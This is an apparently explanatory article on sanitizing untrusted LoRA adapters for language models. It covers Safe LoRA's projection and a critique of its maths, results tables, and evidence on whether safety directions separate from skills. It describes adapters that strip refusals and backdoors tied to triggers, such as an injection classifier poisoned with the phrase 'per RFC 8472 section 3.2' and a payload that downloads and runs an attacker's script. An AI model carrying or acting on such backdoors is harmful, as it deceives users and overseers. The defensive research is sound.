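# Sanitizing untrusted low-rank adapters by projection and pruning

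## What does it mean to sanitize an adapter before loading it?

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA (low-rank adaptation), is a small file of weight changes that gives a large language model a new skill, such as turning plain questions into database queries. People train adapters on their own data and share them on public hubs. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports that one hub, Hugging Face, hosts hundreds of thousands of them. Someone who downloads an adapter usually can't check who trained it or on what data. Sanitizing an adapter means editing its weights before use to remove harmful behavior while keeping the advertised skill. The edits mostly use linear algebra to delete some directions from the weight changes or to keep only selected ones.

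### What the file contains

A language model consists largely of big matrices of numbers. Each matrix W turns an input vector x into an output Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry of every matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left W frozen and trained two thin matrices beside it, so that the layer computes

Wx + ΔWx, with ΔW = βBA.

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B is d_out × r and A is r × d_in, where r is the rank. A maps the input to r numbers, and B maps those to d_out numbers. Each column of B and the matching row of A form a rank component. The update ΔW is the sum of the r components, scaled by β = α/r, where α is a constant that the trainer picks. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026), a study of backdoor removal, uses r = 8 and α = 16, so β = 2. B starts at zero, so an untrained adapter changes nothing. After training, a user can add ΔW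 to W permanently ("merging") or keep the two separate and swap adapters.

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while the rank-8 pair that adapts it has 65,536, about 0.4% as many. Hu and colleagues cut the file for a customized GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB by adapting two matrices per layer at rank 4.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a small adapter file can change what a model does because it amplifies features that the model learned in pretraining but that W does not emphasize. In one layer of GPT-3, they compared a trained update with the part of W that lies in the same directions. That part had a Frobenius norm (defined below) of 0.32, compared with 61.95 for all of W. The update's norm was 6.91, about 21.5 times as large as that part's.

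Later results fit this reading. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct and recovered 73–90% of the reasoning-benchmark performance of a full fine-tune. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used a variant of LoRA and reinforcement learning to raise Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, by training just 13 parameters. Supervised training of the same 13 parameters reached only 83%, so the training method matters too. Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to suffice for every task, such as learning a language absent from pretraining. But a safety-trained model can already produce most of what it refuses to produce. An adapter that unlocks this needs to add little to the model, so its parameter count is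 a poor guide to how much harm it can do.

### Weakened refusals and hidden triggers

Some adapters make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, whatever the wording. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) gave an early demonstration, in which the adapted model refused 5 of the 520 questions in AdvBench, a common set of harmful prompts. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), a rank-16 adapter that disabled refusal in Llama-3 8B Instruct took about ten minutes to train on one GPU, although assembling good training data took more effort. In *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026), refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct degraded rapidly after training on only 10 harmful examples.

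*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, so an honest uploader may publish an unsafe adapter without noticing. LoRA fine-tuning does not always change refusals, however. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) switched to full fine-tuning because LoRA had not been enough to change them in certain models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracks 3,471 original repositories of models stripped of their safeguards and 8,164 redistributions. Those figures cover uncensored models in general and are not a count of unsafe adapters.

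A backdoor, by contrast, is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Lelle trained adapters that classify prompts as benign or as injection attacks (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions). Lelle added 25 attacks that opened with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and were labeled "benign" to 546 clean training examples. The resulting adapter, on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, classified every attack in the test set that opened with the phrase as benign. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7%, the same as that of an adapter trained without the poisoned examples. In Fu and Gao's main example, a model given a technical question with a certain code comment at the end prints a shell command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

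A handful of harmful questions will usually expose an adapter that has lost its refusals, but a backdoored adapter passes the same check unless the tester happens to include the trigger. The weights are also hard to inspect directly for hidden behavior, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). An adapter can combine the two harms. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study adapters that let the model refuse harmful requests unless the trigger is present.

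### Attack success rate

Researchers measure both harms by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts on which the attacker's intended behavior appears, but they define success differently. Hsu and colleagues use no trigger and count any reply without a refusal keyword as a success, averaging the rate over 11 categories of harmful request. A rambling non-answer therefore counts as a success, which is one reason to also look at their second measure, a harmfulness grade from GPT-4. Lelle counts triggered attacks that the classifier labels benign, as well as unreadable answers. An adapter with no poison scores 1.7% on that test.

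An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without knowing the model and the test set, because it can vary with the choice of triggers even within one study. Fu and Gao test some adapters on 12 prompts with the exact training trigger, and again on the same prompts with 20 different suffixes (240 queries). Before any defense, their poisoned adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B has an ASR of 100% on the first test and 60.4% on the second. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures are 100% and 12.9%. The larger model's backdoor works equally well on its training trigger but responds to fewer other suffixes.

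### Judging, modifying, monitoring

One way to handle a suspect adapter is to check it, then load or reject it whole. Lelle's detector does this with a set of probe prompts and with a statistic computed from the weights alone. The weight statistic separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, but its score fell to 0.65 on the 7B model, where 0.5 is chance.

Another approach is to load the adapter unchanged and monitor or steer the model as it runs. Huo and colleagues add correcting vectors to the activations in the model's last eight layers while it generates text. Fu and Gao test an output filter that caught 144 of 145 malicious commands, though they note that it cannot cover free-form persuasion such as phishing text.

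Modifying the adapter falls between these. The user edits B and A once, saves the result and loads it like any other adapter. The most drastic edit is to set B to zero. Fu and Gao tried this on all their poisoned models, and ASR fell to 0%, which shows that the backdoor is entirely in the adapter and the base model is clean. Removing the backdoor this way is trivial, but it also removes the adapter's skill, so a sanitizing method is useful only if it preserves that skill.

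### What the defender has to work with

Methods differ mostly in what they ask the defender to hold:

- The adapter's weights and the model it attaches to. Every method needs the first and nearly everyone has the second. Lelle treats the base model as trustworthy because its publisher versions the weights and anyone can verify them by hash.
- Both the safety-trained model and its untrained base version. Publishers of open models often release the pair. Subtracting one from the other, layer by layer, gives the alignment matrix that Safe LoRA uses for its projection, with no data at all.
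- A few clean prompts. Fu and Gao use 12.
- Some knowledge of the trigger. Fu and Gao try four levels: every true trigger, one trigger out of three, guessed symbols that overlap with none of them, and nothing but polite endings such as "thank you".
- A clean reference, meaning an update trained on trusted data for the same task. Lelle lists this as optional, since a defender who could easily train one might not need the stranger's adapter.

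The defender does not have the adapter's training data, and Fu and Gao also assume the defender has no budget for full fine-tuning. In Lelle's threat model, the attacker controls the data and the training procedure and can test the finished adapter on any input before publishing it, which gives the attacker ample opportunity to test it against known defenses. The attacker cannot alter the base model or the software around it, or insert text into a particular user's prompts. The trigger therefore has to arrive through ordinary input, such as a message that an outsider submits to Lelle's classifier.

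### Directions, sizes and projections

Sanitizing methods need a way to split an update into parts. The standard tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

Each piece takes the input's component along vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs the result along uᵢ. A singular direction is one such pair of input vector vᵢ and output vector uᵢ. The u's are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the v's. The singular values are ordered from largest to smallest, and a rank-r update has at most r nonzero ones.

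The Frobenius norm measures the size of a matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It also equals the square root of σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ², so the squared norm, often called energy, is a sum with one term for each singular direction. Truncation keeps the largest directions and drops the small ones. For any given rank, the result is the closest matrix to the original in Frobenius norm. This doesn't guarantee that truncation removes a harmful component, which may be large or small. Top-direction removal deletes the largest directions instead.

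To sanitize an adapter by projection, the defender first chooses which directions to remove. If the columns of a matrix U are k perpendicular unit vectors, then UUᵀ keeps the part of any vector that lies in the subspace they span, and I − UUᵀ keeps the rest, where I is the identity matrix. Asif and Amiri use the same split on a model's activations, to separate the part that relates to refusal from the part that is free to change during training. For an adapter with update ΔW, (I − UUᵀ)ΔW removes the chosen directions from the update's output. Multiplying on the other side, ΔW(I − UUᵀ), removes the effect of inputs along those directions. Since ΔW = βBA, an output-side projection changes only B and an input-side projection changes only A.

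None of this requires writing out the full matrix ΔW. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, set out the shortcut. A QR factorization splits a thin matrix into a part Q with perpendicular unit columns and a small r × r part R. Apply it to both factors, B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A, and the product becomes

BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ.

The matrix in the middle is only r × r. Its SVD is ÛΣV̂ᵀ, and multiplying Û by Q_B and V̂ by Q_A returns the factors to full width. Because Q_B and Q_A preserve lengths and angles, the result is the exact SVD of BA, and multiplying the singular values by β gives the SVD of ΔW. The number of steps grows as (d_out + d_in)r² + r³. For a 4,096-wide matrix at rank 8, that is roughly half a million steps, compared with about 69 billion for a direct SVD, ignoring constant factors. Real adapters are in this range: *Post-Optimization Adaptive Rank Allocation for LoRA*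 (2026) gives typical widths in the thousands and ranks from 8 to 64. In *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026), the same method also reduces memory from several gibibytes per adapter to a few tens of mebibytes.

*Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (2026) describes how to convert an edited set of singular values t₁, …, tᵣ back into adapter matrices by multiplying each uᵢ by √tᵢ to get a column of the new B, and each vᵢᵀ by √tᵢ to get a row of the new A. The rank and scaling factor stay the same, so the edited file loads in the same software.

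Rank components differ from singular directions, although there are at most r of each. Han and colleagues stress that one update has infinitely many factorizations, because BG and G⁻¹A have the same product as B and A for any invertible r × r matrix G. Changing the factorization leaves the singular directions the same, apart from signs and tied singular values, but can completely change the rank components. The result of pruning rank components therefore depends on which factorization the attacker chose or training happened to produce.

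### A worked example

Suppose a model has three-dimensional inputs and outputs, and an update to it has two parts, a skill and a backdoor. The skill is 2·u·vᵀ with u = v = (1,0,0), so it responds to the first input coordinate and writes to the first output coordinate. The backdoor is 3·p·qᵀ with p = q = (0,1,0), so its trigger is in the second input coordinate and its payload is in the second output coordinate. Here β = 1. The update's singular values are 3 and 2, and its Frobenius norm is √13, about 3.6.

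Truncating to rank 1 keeps the larger direction, which is the backdoor, and deletes the skill. Projecting out p on the output side removes the backdoor and keeps the skill. Removing the top direction would also work here, but only because the backdoor is the larger part. If the 2 and the 3 were swapped, it would delete the skill.

The effect of pruning rank components depends on how the update is factored. If B's columns are 2u and 3p, dropping the second column removes the backdoor without affecting the skill. But the same update can also be factored with columns (2u + 3p)/√2 and (−2u + 3p)/√2, and rows (v + q)ᵀ/√2 and (−v + q)ᵀ/√2. Dropping either of these components removes only half of the backdoor along with half of the skill, and the skill's input and the backdoor's trigger each produce some of the other's output.

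There is no reason to expect real skills and backdoors to be orthogonal. If p = (1,1,0)/√2 and everything else stays the same, the payload shares part of its output direction with the skill. On the input (1,0,0), the skill should produce (2,0,0). Projecting out p turns that into (1,−1,0), which has half the squared length (2 instead of 4) and points 45 degrees away from the correct output.

The SVD does not help separate the skill from the trigger response. The singular values are now about 3.38 and 1.26, and the leading input direction is roughly (0.50, 0.87, 0), which mixes the skill's input with the trigger's. Rank-1 truncation keeps nearly all of the trigger response and a distorted copy of the skill, while removing the top direction deletes most of both.

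Projecting out q on the input side, by contrast, leaves the skill intact. The update no longer responds to the second input coordinate, which removes the backdoor, and (1,0,0) still produces (2,0,0). This works because the trigger and the skill have perpendicular input directions, even though their output directions overlap. If the trigger also resembled the skill's ordinary inputs, projection on either side would damage the skill.

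## How does projection onto a safety-aligned subspace work?

A defender who sanitizes an adapter by projection usually doesn't know which directions in its update are harmful. Safe LoRA, introduced by Hsu and colleagues, takes its directions from the alignment matrix, which is the difference between a safety-trained chat model and its base model. It keeps the part of the adapter's update that lies along these directions and discards the rest. The hypothesis is that updates weaken refusals when they depart far from them.

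### The alignment matrix

For each weight matrix that the adapter modifies, the alignment matrix is

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned.

V captures more than safety training. Chat training also teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and subtraction does not separate these changes from the safety ones.

It should be possible to get a purer difference between the aligned and unaligned models. Hsu and colleagues also built V using an unaligned model that they had fine-tuned on a few harmful samples, in place of the base model. They applied both versions of Safe LoRA to an adapter trained only on harmful examples, and GPT-4 gave the two results very similar harmfulness grades. They settled on the base model, which anyone can download. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) found something similar on Qwen-2-7B-Instruct in *SafeMERGE*. They built the subspace once from the base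 model and once from a model tuned on 500 safety examples, and most of the projections stayed the same. Perhaps V captures the same safety directions however one builds it, but the same results would appear if the edit hardly depended on V's directions.

### From the matrix to an edit

If the columns of V are linearly independent, the matrix

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

projects any vector onto the subspace that those columns span. (When the columns are perpendicular unit vectors, this reduces to the UUᵀ of the previous section.) Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with ĈΔW. This is an output-side projection, so it changes only B.

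Building Ĉ took 2.17 seconds per layer on an H100 GPU because of the matrix inverse. Hsu and colleagues therefore proposed a substitute,

C = VVᵀ/‖V‖_F,

which took 0.0086 seconds. For an adapter with 64 edited matrices, the substitute saves a little over two minutes in total.

Projecting every layer tends to damage the adapter's skill, so Safe LoRA first scores each layer by how much the projection would change the update's direction:

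score = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩_F / (‖ΔW‖_F ‖CΔW‖_F).

Here ⟨X, Y⟩_F is the sum of the products of the matching entries of two matrices, so the score is the cosine similarity between the original and the projected update. A score of 1 means projection changes only the update's size. The user either sets a threshold τ and edits every layer that scores below it, or edits the K layers with the lowest scores.

### Tests on harmful fine-tuning

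Hsu and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model has 32 attention layers and so 64 adapted matrices, each of which they count as a separate layer. One training set, PureBad, contains 100 harmful examples. Another mixes the same 100 examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries, to imitate a user who teaches the model a real skill while slipping in harmful examples.

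Safe LoRA was compared with two other defenses. SafeInstr adds harmful questions with safe answers to the training data. Backdoor Enhanced Alignment (BEA) adds examples that tie safe behavior to a secret prompt, which then works as a benign trigger. Both require control over training, so someone who downloads a finished adapter can't use either.

In the table below, utility for PureBad is the MT-Bench score, GPT-4's grade from 1 to 10 for general chat answers. For the mixed data, utility is Rouge-1 F1, which measures word overlap with reference summaries. Harmfulness scores run from 1 (safest) to 5.

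| Training data | Method | Llama-2 utility | Llama-2 harmfulness | Llama-2 ASR | Llama-3 utility | Llama-3 harmfulness | Llama-3 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PureBad | Unmodified model | 6.31 | 1.058 | 3.03% | 5.18 | 1.097 | 7.27% |
| PureBad | Plain LoRA | 4.54 | 4.66 | 95.76% | 5.85 | 4.637 | 94.85% |
| PureBad | SafeInstr | 5.74 | 1.064 | 1.21% | 5.82 | 1.11 | 3.64% |
| PureBad | BEA | 5.87 | 1.203 | 7.58% | 6.89 | 1.31 | 10.91% |
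| PureBad | Safe LoRA | 6.34 | 1.055 | 3.03% | 5.05 | 1.10 | 6.36% |
| Mixed | Unmodified model | 34% | 1.058 | 3.03% | 28.66% | 1.097 | 6.36% |
| Mixed | Plain LoRA | 50.66% | 2.63 | 45.45% | 49.37% | 1.65 | 20.61% |
| Mixed | SafeInstr | 50.21% | 1.32 | 10.30% | 48.92% | 1.236 | 8.48% |
| Mixed | BEA | 49.89% | 1.482 | 14.55% | 49.97% | 1.288 | 10.91% |
| Mixed | Safe LoRA | 49.79% | 1.297 | 8.79% | 49.04% | 1.268 | 10.30% |

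Hsu and colleagues projected all the layers for PureBad. For the mixed data on Llama-2, they projected the 7 of 64 layers (about 11%) selected by a threshold of 0.35. On Llama-3 they projected about 35% of the layers, and they attribute the higher share to that model's weaker alignment.

The mixed data provide the better test because the adapter also learns a useful skill that projection could damage. On Llama-2, Safe LoRA reduced ASR from 45.45% to 8.79% and lowered summary quality by less than a point. An adapter trained only on the summaries had an ASR of 9.70%, so Safe LoRA made the poisoned adapter about as safe as one trained without the harmful data. SafeInstr did nearly as well as Safe LoRA on Llama-2 and slightly better on Llama-3.

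Results varied more on other data and models. Alpaca is a set of 50,098 ordinary instructions with no harmful examples, yet training on it raised Llama-2's ASR to 86.67%. Safe LoRA reduced this to 6.67%, while SafeInstr and BEA left it at 80% or more. The comparison favors Safe LoRA because the other two defenses each used only ten added examples. On Gemma with the mixed data, Safe LoRA cut ASR from 93.33% to 32.42%, and the summary score fell from 49.95% to 46.49%.

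Hsu and colleagues also tested mixed data with harmful shares of 10%, 30% and 50%, projecting 7, 18 and 34 layers respectively. ASR after projection stayed between 8.79% and 12%. However, they chose the number of layers using the known poison rate, which a downloader does not have. The undefended adapter in the 10% run had an ASR of 18.18%, compared with 45.45% in the main experiment, although the settings were nominally the same. Differences of a few percentage points between defenses are therefore weak evidence that one works better.

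### The exact projector leaves the update unchanged

Llama-2-7B's query and value matrices are 4,096 × 4,096, so V is square. The formula for Ĉ needs the inverse of VᵀV, which for a square V exists only if V itself is invertible. In that case

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = V V⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹Vᵀ = I.

If V is invertible, its 4,096 independent columns span the whole 4,096-dimensional space, so projecting onto that span changes nothing. ĈΔW equals ΔW, every layer scores exactly 1, and no threshold below 1 selects any of them. If V is not invertible, the formula is undefined. A pseudoinverse would fix this, but the resulting projection would remove only the output directions outside the span of V's columns, and full training of a chat model probably leaves few or none of those.

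The value matrices of Llama-3-8B are 1,024 × 4,096, so for them VᵀV is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of rank at most 1,024 and has no inverse. With a pseudoinverse, Ĉ is again the identity as long as V's 1,024 rows are linearly independent.

Hsu and colleagues nevertheless report that Ĉ worked. On the PureBad adapter for Llama-2, it gave a harmfulness score of 1.18 and an MT-Bench score of 5.96. An identity matrix would have left these at the plain adapter's scores of 4.66 for harmfulness and 4.54 for MT-Bench. The reported scores are much closer to those of the unmodified chat model, as though Ĉ had removed most of the update.

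Rounding error is one possible cause. Forming VᵀV squares the ratio between V's largest and smallest singular values, and when the squared ratio is very large, the computed inverse can be mostly error. The published code doesn't show whether this is the cause. The sample code in the Safe LoRA paper computes the substitute C, and Djuhera and colleagues, who followed the official repository, give the same formula. Running Safe LoRA in this form therefore never uses Ĉ.

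The stated rationale for the method also mixes two kinds of projection. Hsu and colleagues describe V as a safety-related vector in the space of all matrices. Projecting onto that single vector would turn every update into a multiple of V and erase any skill. Ĉ projects onto the span of V's columns, which is normally the entire output space. A useful safety subspace would need more than one dimension but fewer than the full space has. The span of V's leading singular directions would be one example, but neither formula selects such a subspace.

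### The substitute shrinks the update

The substitute C does change the adapter, but it isn't a projector. Let σ₁, σ₂, … be V's singular values and u₁, u₂, … its output directions. Then

C = Σᵢ (σᵢ²/‖V‖_F) uᵢuᵢᵀ,

so C multiplies the part of the update along each uᵢ by σᵢ²/‖V‖_F. A projector would multiply it by 0 or 1.

The squared singular values add up to ‖V‖_F², so these factors add up to ‖V‖_F, and their mean over 4,096 directions is ‖V‖_F/4,096. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this mean equals the root-mean-square entry of V, which is roughly how far chat training moved a typical weight, so it could reach 1 only if a typical weight had moved by about 1.

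Real weights are far smaller than that. The GPT-3 matrix that Hu and colleagues measured is 12,288 by 12,288 and has a norm of 61.95, so its root-mean-square entry is about 0.005. If Llama's weights are roughly similar in size and chat training changed them by only a fraction of their value, C multiplies an average direction by well under 0.01.

An update keeps more of its size in some directions than in others. The factor for each direction equals ‖V‖_F times the share of V's energy in that direction. If ‖V‖_F were 2 and the leading direction held 10% of the energy, its factor would be 0.2, and an update only along that direction would keep a fifth of its size. If V were large enough, a factor could exceed 1 and amplify the update. Doubling V doubles C, whereas a true projector onto V's columns would not change.

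In the three-dimensional example from the previous section, the update writes a skill of size 2 to the first output coordinate and a backdoor of size 3 to the second. If V is diagonal with entries 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, then ‖V‖_F = 0.7 and the exact projector is the identity, which leaves both parts unchanged. C scales the three coordinates by about 0.51, 0.13 and 0.06, which reduces the skill to 1.03 and the backdoor to 0.39. Dividing V by ten reduces the skill to 0.10 and the backdoor to 0.04. The similarity score is 0.81 in both cases because a cosine does not depend on size, so the score cannot be used to predict how severe the edit will be.

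The score also doesn't depend on the sign of the update. Its numerator equals ‖VᵀΔW‖_F²/‖V‖_F, which is never negative and doesn't change if ΔW becomes −ΔW. For example, an adapter update of −σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, where v₁ is the input direction that V pairs with u₁, cancels the largest single component of the alignment training. C only rescales this update, so its score is 1 and no threshold below 1 selects it. An update that opposes the safety direction therefore scores as high as one that reinforces it, although Djuhera and colleagues read a low score as a sign that an update is orthogonal or opposed to that direction.

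### Projection or deletion?

If C nearly deletes the update to each layer it edits, then editing every layer should return the unmodified chat model. The PureBad results fit this closely. On Llama-2, Safe LoRA's three scores are almost identical to the unmodified model's. On Llama-3, the harmful adapter raised the MT-Bench score from 5.18 to 5.85, and the edit lowered it to 5.05, removing the adapter's benefit along with its harm. Hsu and colleagues also applied C to a full fine-tune of Llama-2 on PureBad and again got roughly the original model's scores (6.40, 1.05 and 3.03%). None of these runs shows that projecting an adapter is better than not loading it.

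Near-deletion of the update would also explain why Hsu and colleagues' method of building V made so little difference, and it weakens their reason for projecting every PureBad layer. They justified that choice with a second similarity measure, built from 1/(1 + ‖CΔW − ΔW‖) in each layer. On Llama-2 it was 0.80 for Alpaca, 0.73 for the mixed data and 0.45 for PureBad, and they took the low PureBad score as a sign of training in an unsafe direction. But if C is close to zero, the formula reduces to roughly 1/(1 + ‖ΔW‖) and mainly measures the size of the update. On Llama-3 they trained the PureBad adapter with a learning rate ten times that of the mixed one, which by itself would tend to produce a larger update.

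Projection could matter more with the mixed data, since 57 of Llama-2's 64 layers kept their original updates. But those 57 layers might preserve the summarizing skill just as well if the updates in the other seven were removed rather than projected. A direct control would set B to zero in the same seven layers and repeat the tests. Two later methods are similar to this control. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) compares each update with its projection, using the same kind of aligned-minus-unaligned difference, and then prunes layers. *S3LoRA* (2025) prunes 10 layers on Llama-2-7B-Chat to match the number it attributes to Safe LoRA, but ranks them by its own score. In its tests, pruning 10 layers gave better safety and utility than the other numbers tried. Removing whole layers can therefore work, but neither method isolates what the projection contributes, because both choose their layers differently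 from Safe LoRA.

The cosine similarity score could be a good way to choose layers even if the edit that follows is close to deletion. SafeMERGE, by Djuhera and colleagues, uses the same score but blends each selected layer with the matching layer of a safety-trained adapter. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on GSM8K math problems, it cut unsafe replies to DirectHarm, a set of harmful prompts, from 28.3% to 8.8%, with math accuracy of 78.5%. When layers were chosen by Euclidean distance instead, unsafe replies fell only to 17.4% and accuracy was only 42.1%. Cosine similarity selected better layers here, although the two measures may also have selected different numbers of them.

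### Triggered backdoors

Hsu and colleagues did not test Safe LoRA on triggered backdoors, but there are two reasons in its formulas to expect a backdoor to be harder to remove. First, the score covers a layer's whole update, so a small backdoor next to a large skill barely changes the score. Second, the edit leaves A unchanged, so the adapter still responds to the trigger's input direction, and the edit can only weaken or redirect the resulting output.

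*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports direct tests on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. One attack, BackdoorUnalign, trains an adapter that makes the model comply with harmful requests when a Shakespeare trigger is present. Safe LoRA projected about half of the adapter's layers. The test used 50 harmful prompts with and without the trigger.

| Model | Triggered ASR before | Triggered ASR after | Untriggered ASR before | Untriggered ASR after |
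|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Llama-3B | 74% | 62% | 12% | 14% |
| Llama-3B-Instruct | 80% | 70% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen-4B | 62% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-4B-Instruct | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 50 prompts, a ten-point drop is a difference of five prompts. The only large reduction was on Qwen-4B, where the backdoor still worked on more than a third of the prompts. Llama-1B provides little evidence about backdoors, because it complied with nearly every harmful prompt even without the trigger. It is also a base model, so its underlying weights had no refusal behavior for Safe LoRA to restore.

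A second attack, EmbedX, makes a text classifier give the attacker's label. It stores its triggers in the model's token embeddings, outside the adapter matrices that Safe LoRA edits. Across three models and two classification tasks, ASR started at 100%. Projecting about half the layers lowered it to 0% in one case and to 51.2% and 80.2% in two others, but it stayed at or above 99.8% in the remaining three. On Qwen-4B, projection lowered accuracy on a news-classification task from 90% to 58% and left ASR at 99.8%. An attacker who can distribute only an adapter's B and A matrices could not mount this attack, so it matters less for Lelle's threat model.

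LoRATK is closer to the case of a downloaded adapter. The attacker trains a backdoor adapter on only the feed-forward layers, then merges it with an ordinary task adapter on the attention layers. In the test, Safe LoRA edited the backdoor adapter separately before the merge, an advantage that a real defender would not have. On Llama-3B-Instruct and Qwen-4B-Instruct, with two trigger strategies each, ASR started between 89.9% and 96.0% and fell by at most 4 points. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, rose by about a point or less.

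The backdoor may have survived because the selection left some feed-forward layers unedited, and those were enough to carry it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle* instead argues that the alignment signal is mainly in the attention layers, which makes V a poor guide in the feed-forward layers. That explanation is less likely because Safe LoRA keeps whatever overlaps with V's strong directions, so a backdoor unrelated to V should lose more of its strength in each projected layer than one that resembles V.

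## Is there a distinct safety subspace to project onto?

Safe LoRA's formulas do not pick out a small safety subspace, but a better projection might if two conditions hold. Safety training must change each weight matrix along relatively few directions, and ordinary skills must rely mostly on other directions. The second condition is harder to meet. If safety depends on ten output directions that a math adapter also uses, editing them also changes its math ability. Researchers still design defenses around this premise. For example, *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* starts by splitting a model's weights into safety-relevant and safety-irrelevant components.

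### Evidence that safety is separable

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LSSF*, argue that a low-rank safety subspace exists, stays stable during fine-tuning and is isolated from general capabilities. Their method adds a correction to the fine-tuned model and leaves the adapter's update in place. They first fine-tuned the safe model on 500 harmful questions with harmful answers, then subtracted the resulting unsafe weights from the safe ones. For each layer, the difference is a matrix S that points from the unsafe weights to the safe ones.

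S also contains changes that hurt general performance, so they filter it. They run 128 harmful questions, paired with refusals, through the safe model and record each layer's outputs. The leading singular directions of those outputs form the columns of U, and the method adds αUUᵀS to the layer's weights, where α sets the strength. (A refinement gives the strongest directions extra weight.)

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an adapter for classifying news, this raised refusals on AdvBench from 4% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 86% to 85%. RESTA, an earlier method that adds all of S, raised refusals to only 51% and cut accuracy to 69%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the two methods nearly tied, both with 92% accuracy and with refusals of 100% and 99%. Filtering also makes the added matrix smaller, which could account for some of the accuracy it preserved on Llama.

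Another of their experiments is better evidence of separation. Zhou and colleagues trained a LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with jailbreak data to make the model safer. Refusals on AdvBench rose from 87% to 99%, but the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 81.65 to 45.79. When they added only the part of that change that passed their filter to the original model, refusals again reached 99% and IFEval stayed at 82.42. Most of the damage evidently came from the part they filtered out.

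The experiment shows that one can strengthen refusals along these directions with little loss of skill. It doesn't test whether an untrusted adapter's skill uses the same directions, which a defender needs to know before editing the adapter.

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse jailbreak prompts, using 4,000 such prompts paired with safe answers and no general data. With LoRA, the success rate of WildJailbreak test attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 18.3% to 0.45%, while the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 54.5 to 53.5. Full fine-tuning on the same data reduced the MMLU score to 9.3, at least partly because the model had begun refusing harmless questions.

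To explain the difference, they compared the top eight input directions of each safety update with the top eight of the original weight matrix. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the largest inner product between the two sets was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. The LoRA updates were also larger in most layers, so the milder side effects can't come simply from a smaller change.

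But eight directions are too few to show that the safety update is "orthogonal to the model's own transformations." In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama's hidden states, two random unit vectors have an inner product of around 0.016, and the largest of 64 such products would be roughly 0.04, so a value below 0.1 is not far from chance. A full-rank weight matrix also acts on every input direction, so no update can be orthogonal to all of it. Low overlap with the dominant directions may be common among LoRA updates, since Hu and colleagues found that LoRA amplifies directions that the original weights do not emphasize. Mou and colleagues did find more overlap for adapters trained on finance and code than for the safety adapter, which suggests that safety is somewhat special.

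### Evidence that safety and skills overlap

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the premise most directly, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they took the top k output directions of the alignment matrix as the columns of U_k and built the projector U_kU_kᵀ. These directions span the kind of subspace that Safe LoRA's rationale calls for. They repeated the tests with a subspace taken from base models they had tuned only on safe responses.

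They then fine-tuned models on math problems, harmful answers, or a mixture of the two, and projected the updates. As controls, they used randomly chosen singular directions of the same matrix and directions from a random matrix.

For both math and harmful updates, the share of energy that survived projection onto the top k alignment directions rose linearly with k, as it did for random directions, so neither kind of update was concentrated in the top directions. But for the same energy, a math update projected onto the top directions improved math more than one projected onto random directions, and a harmful update did more harm.

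The runs on mixed data show how closely the two effects track each other. On Qwen-2.5 3B, training raised math accuracy from 61% to 73% and a harmfulness grade, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.47 to 1.99. Keeping the top half of the alignment directions preserved a third of the accuracy gain and about two fifths of the added harmfulness. Keeping the top three quarters preserved a little over half of each. (Even keeping 99% lost about a third of the accuracy gain. A likely reason is that k is a share of the matrix's smaller dimension, so for a matrix with many more outputs than inputs, even the full set of directions covers only part of the output space.)

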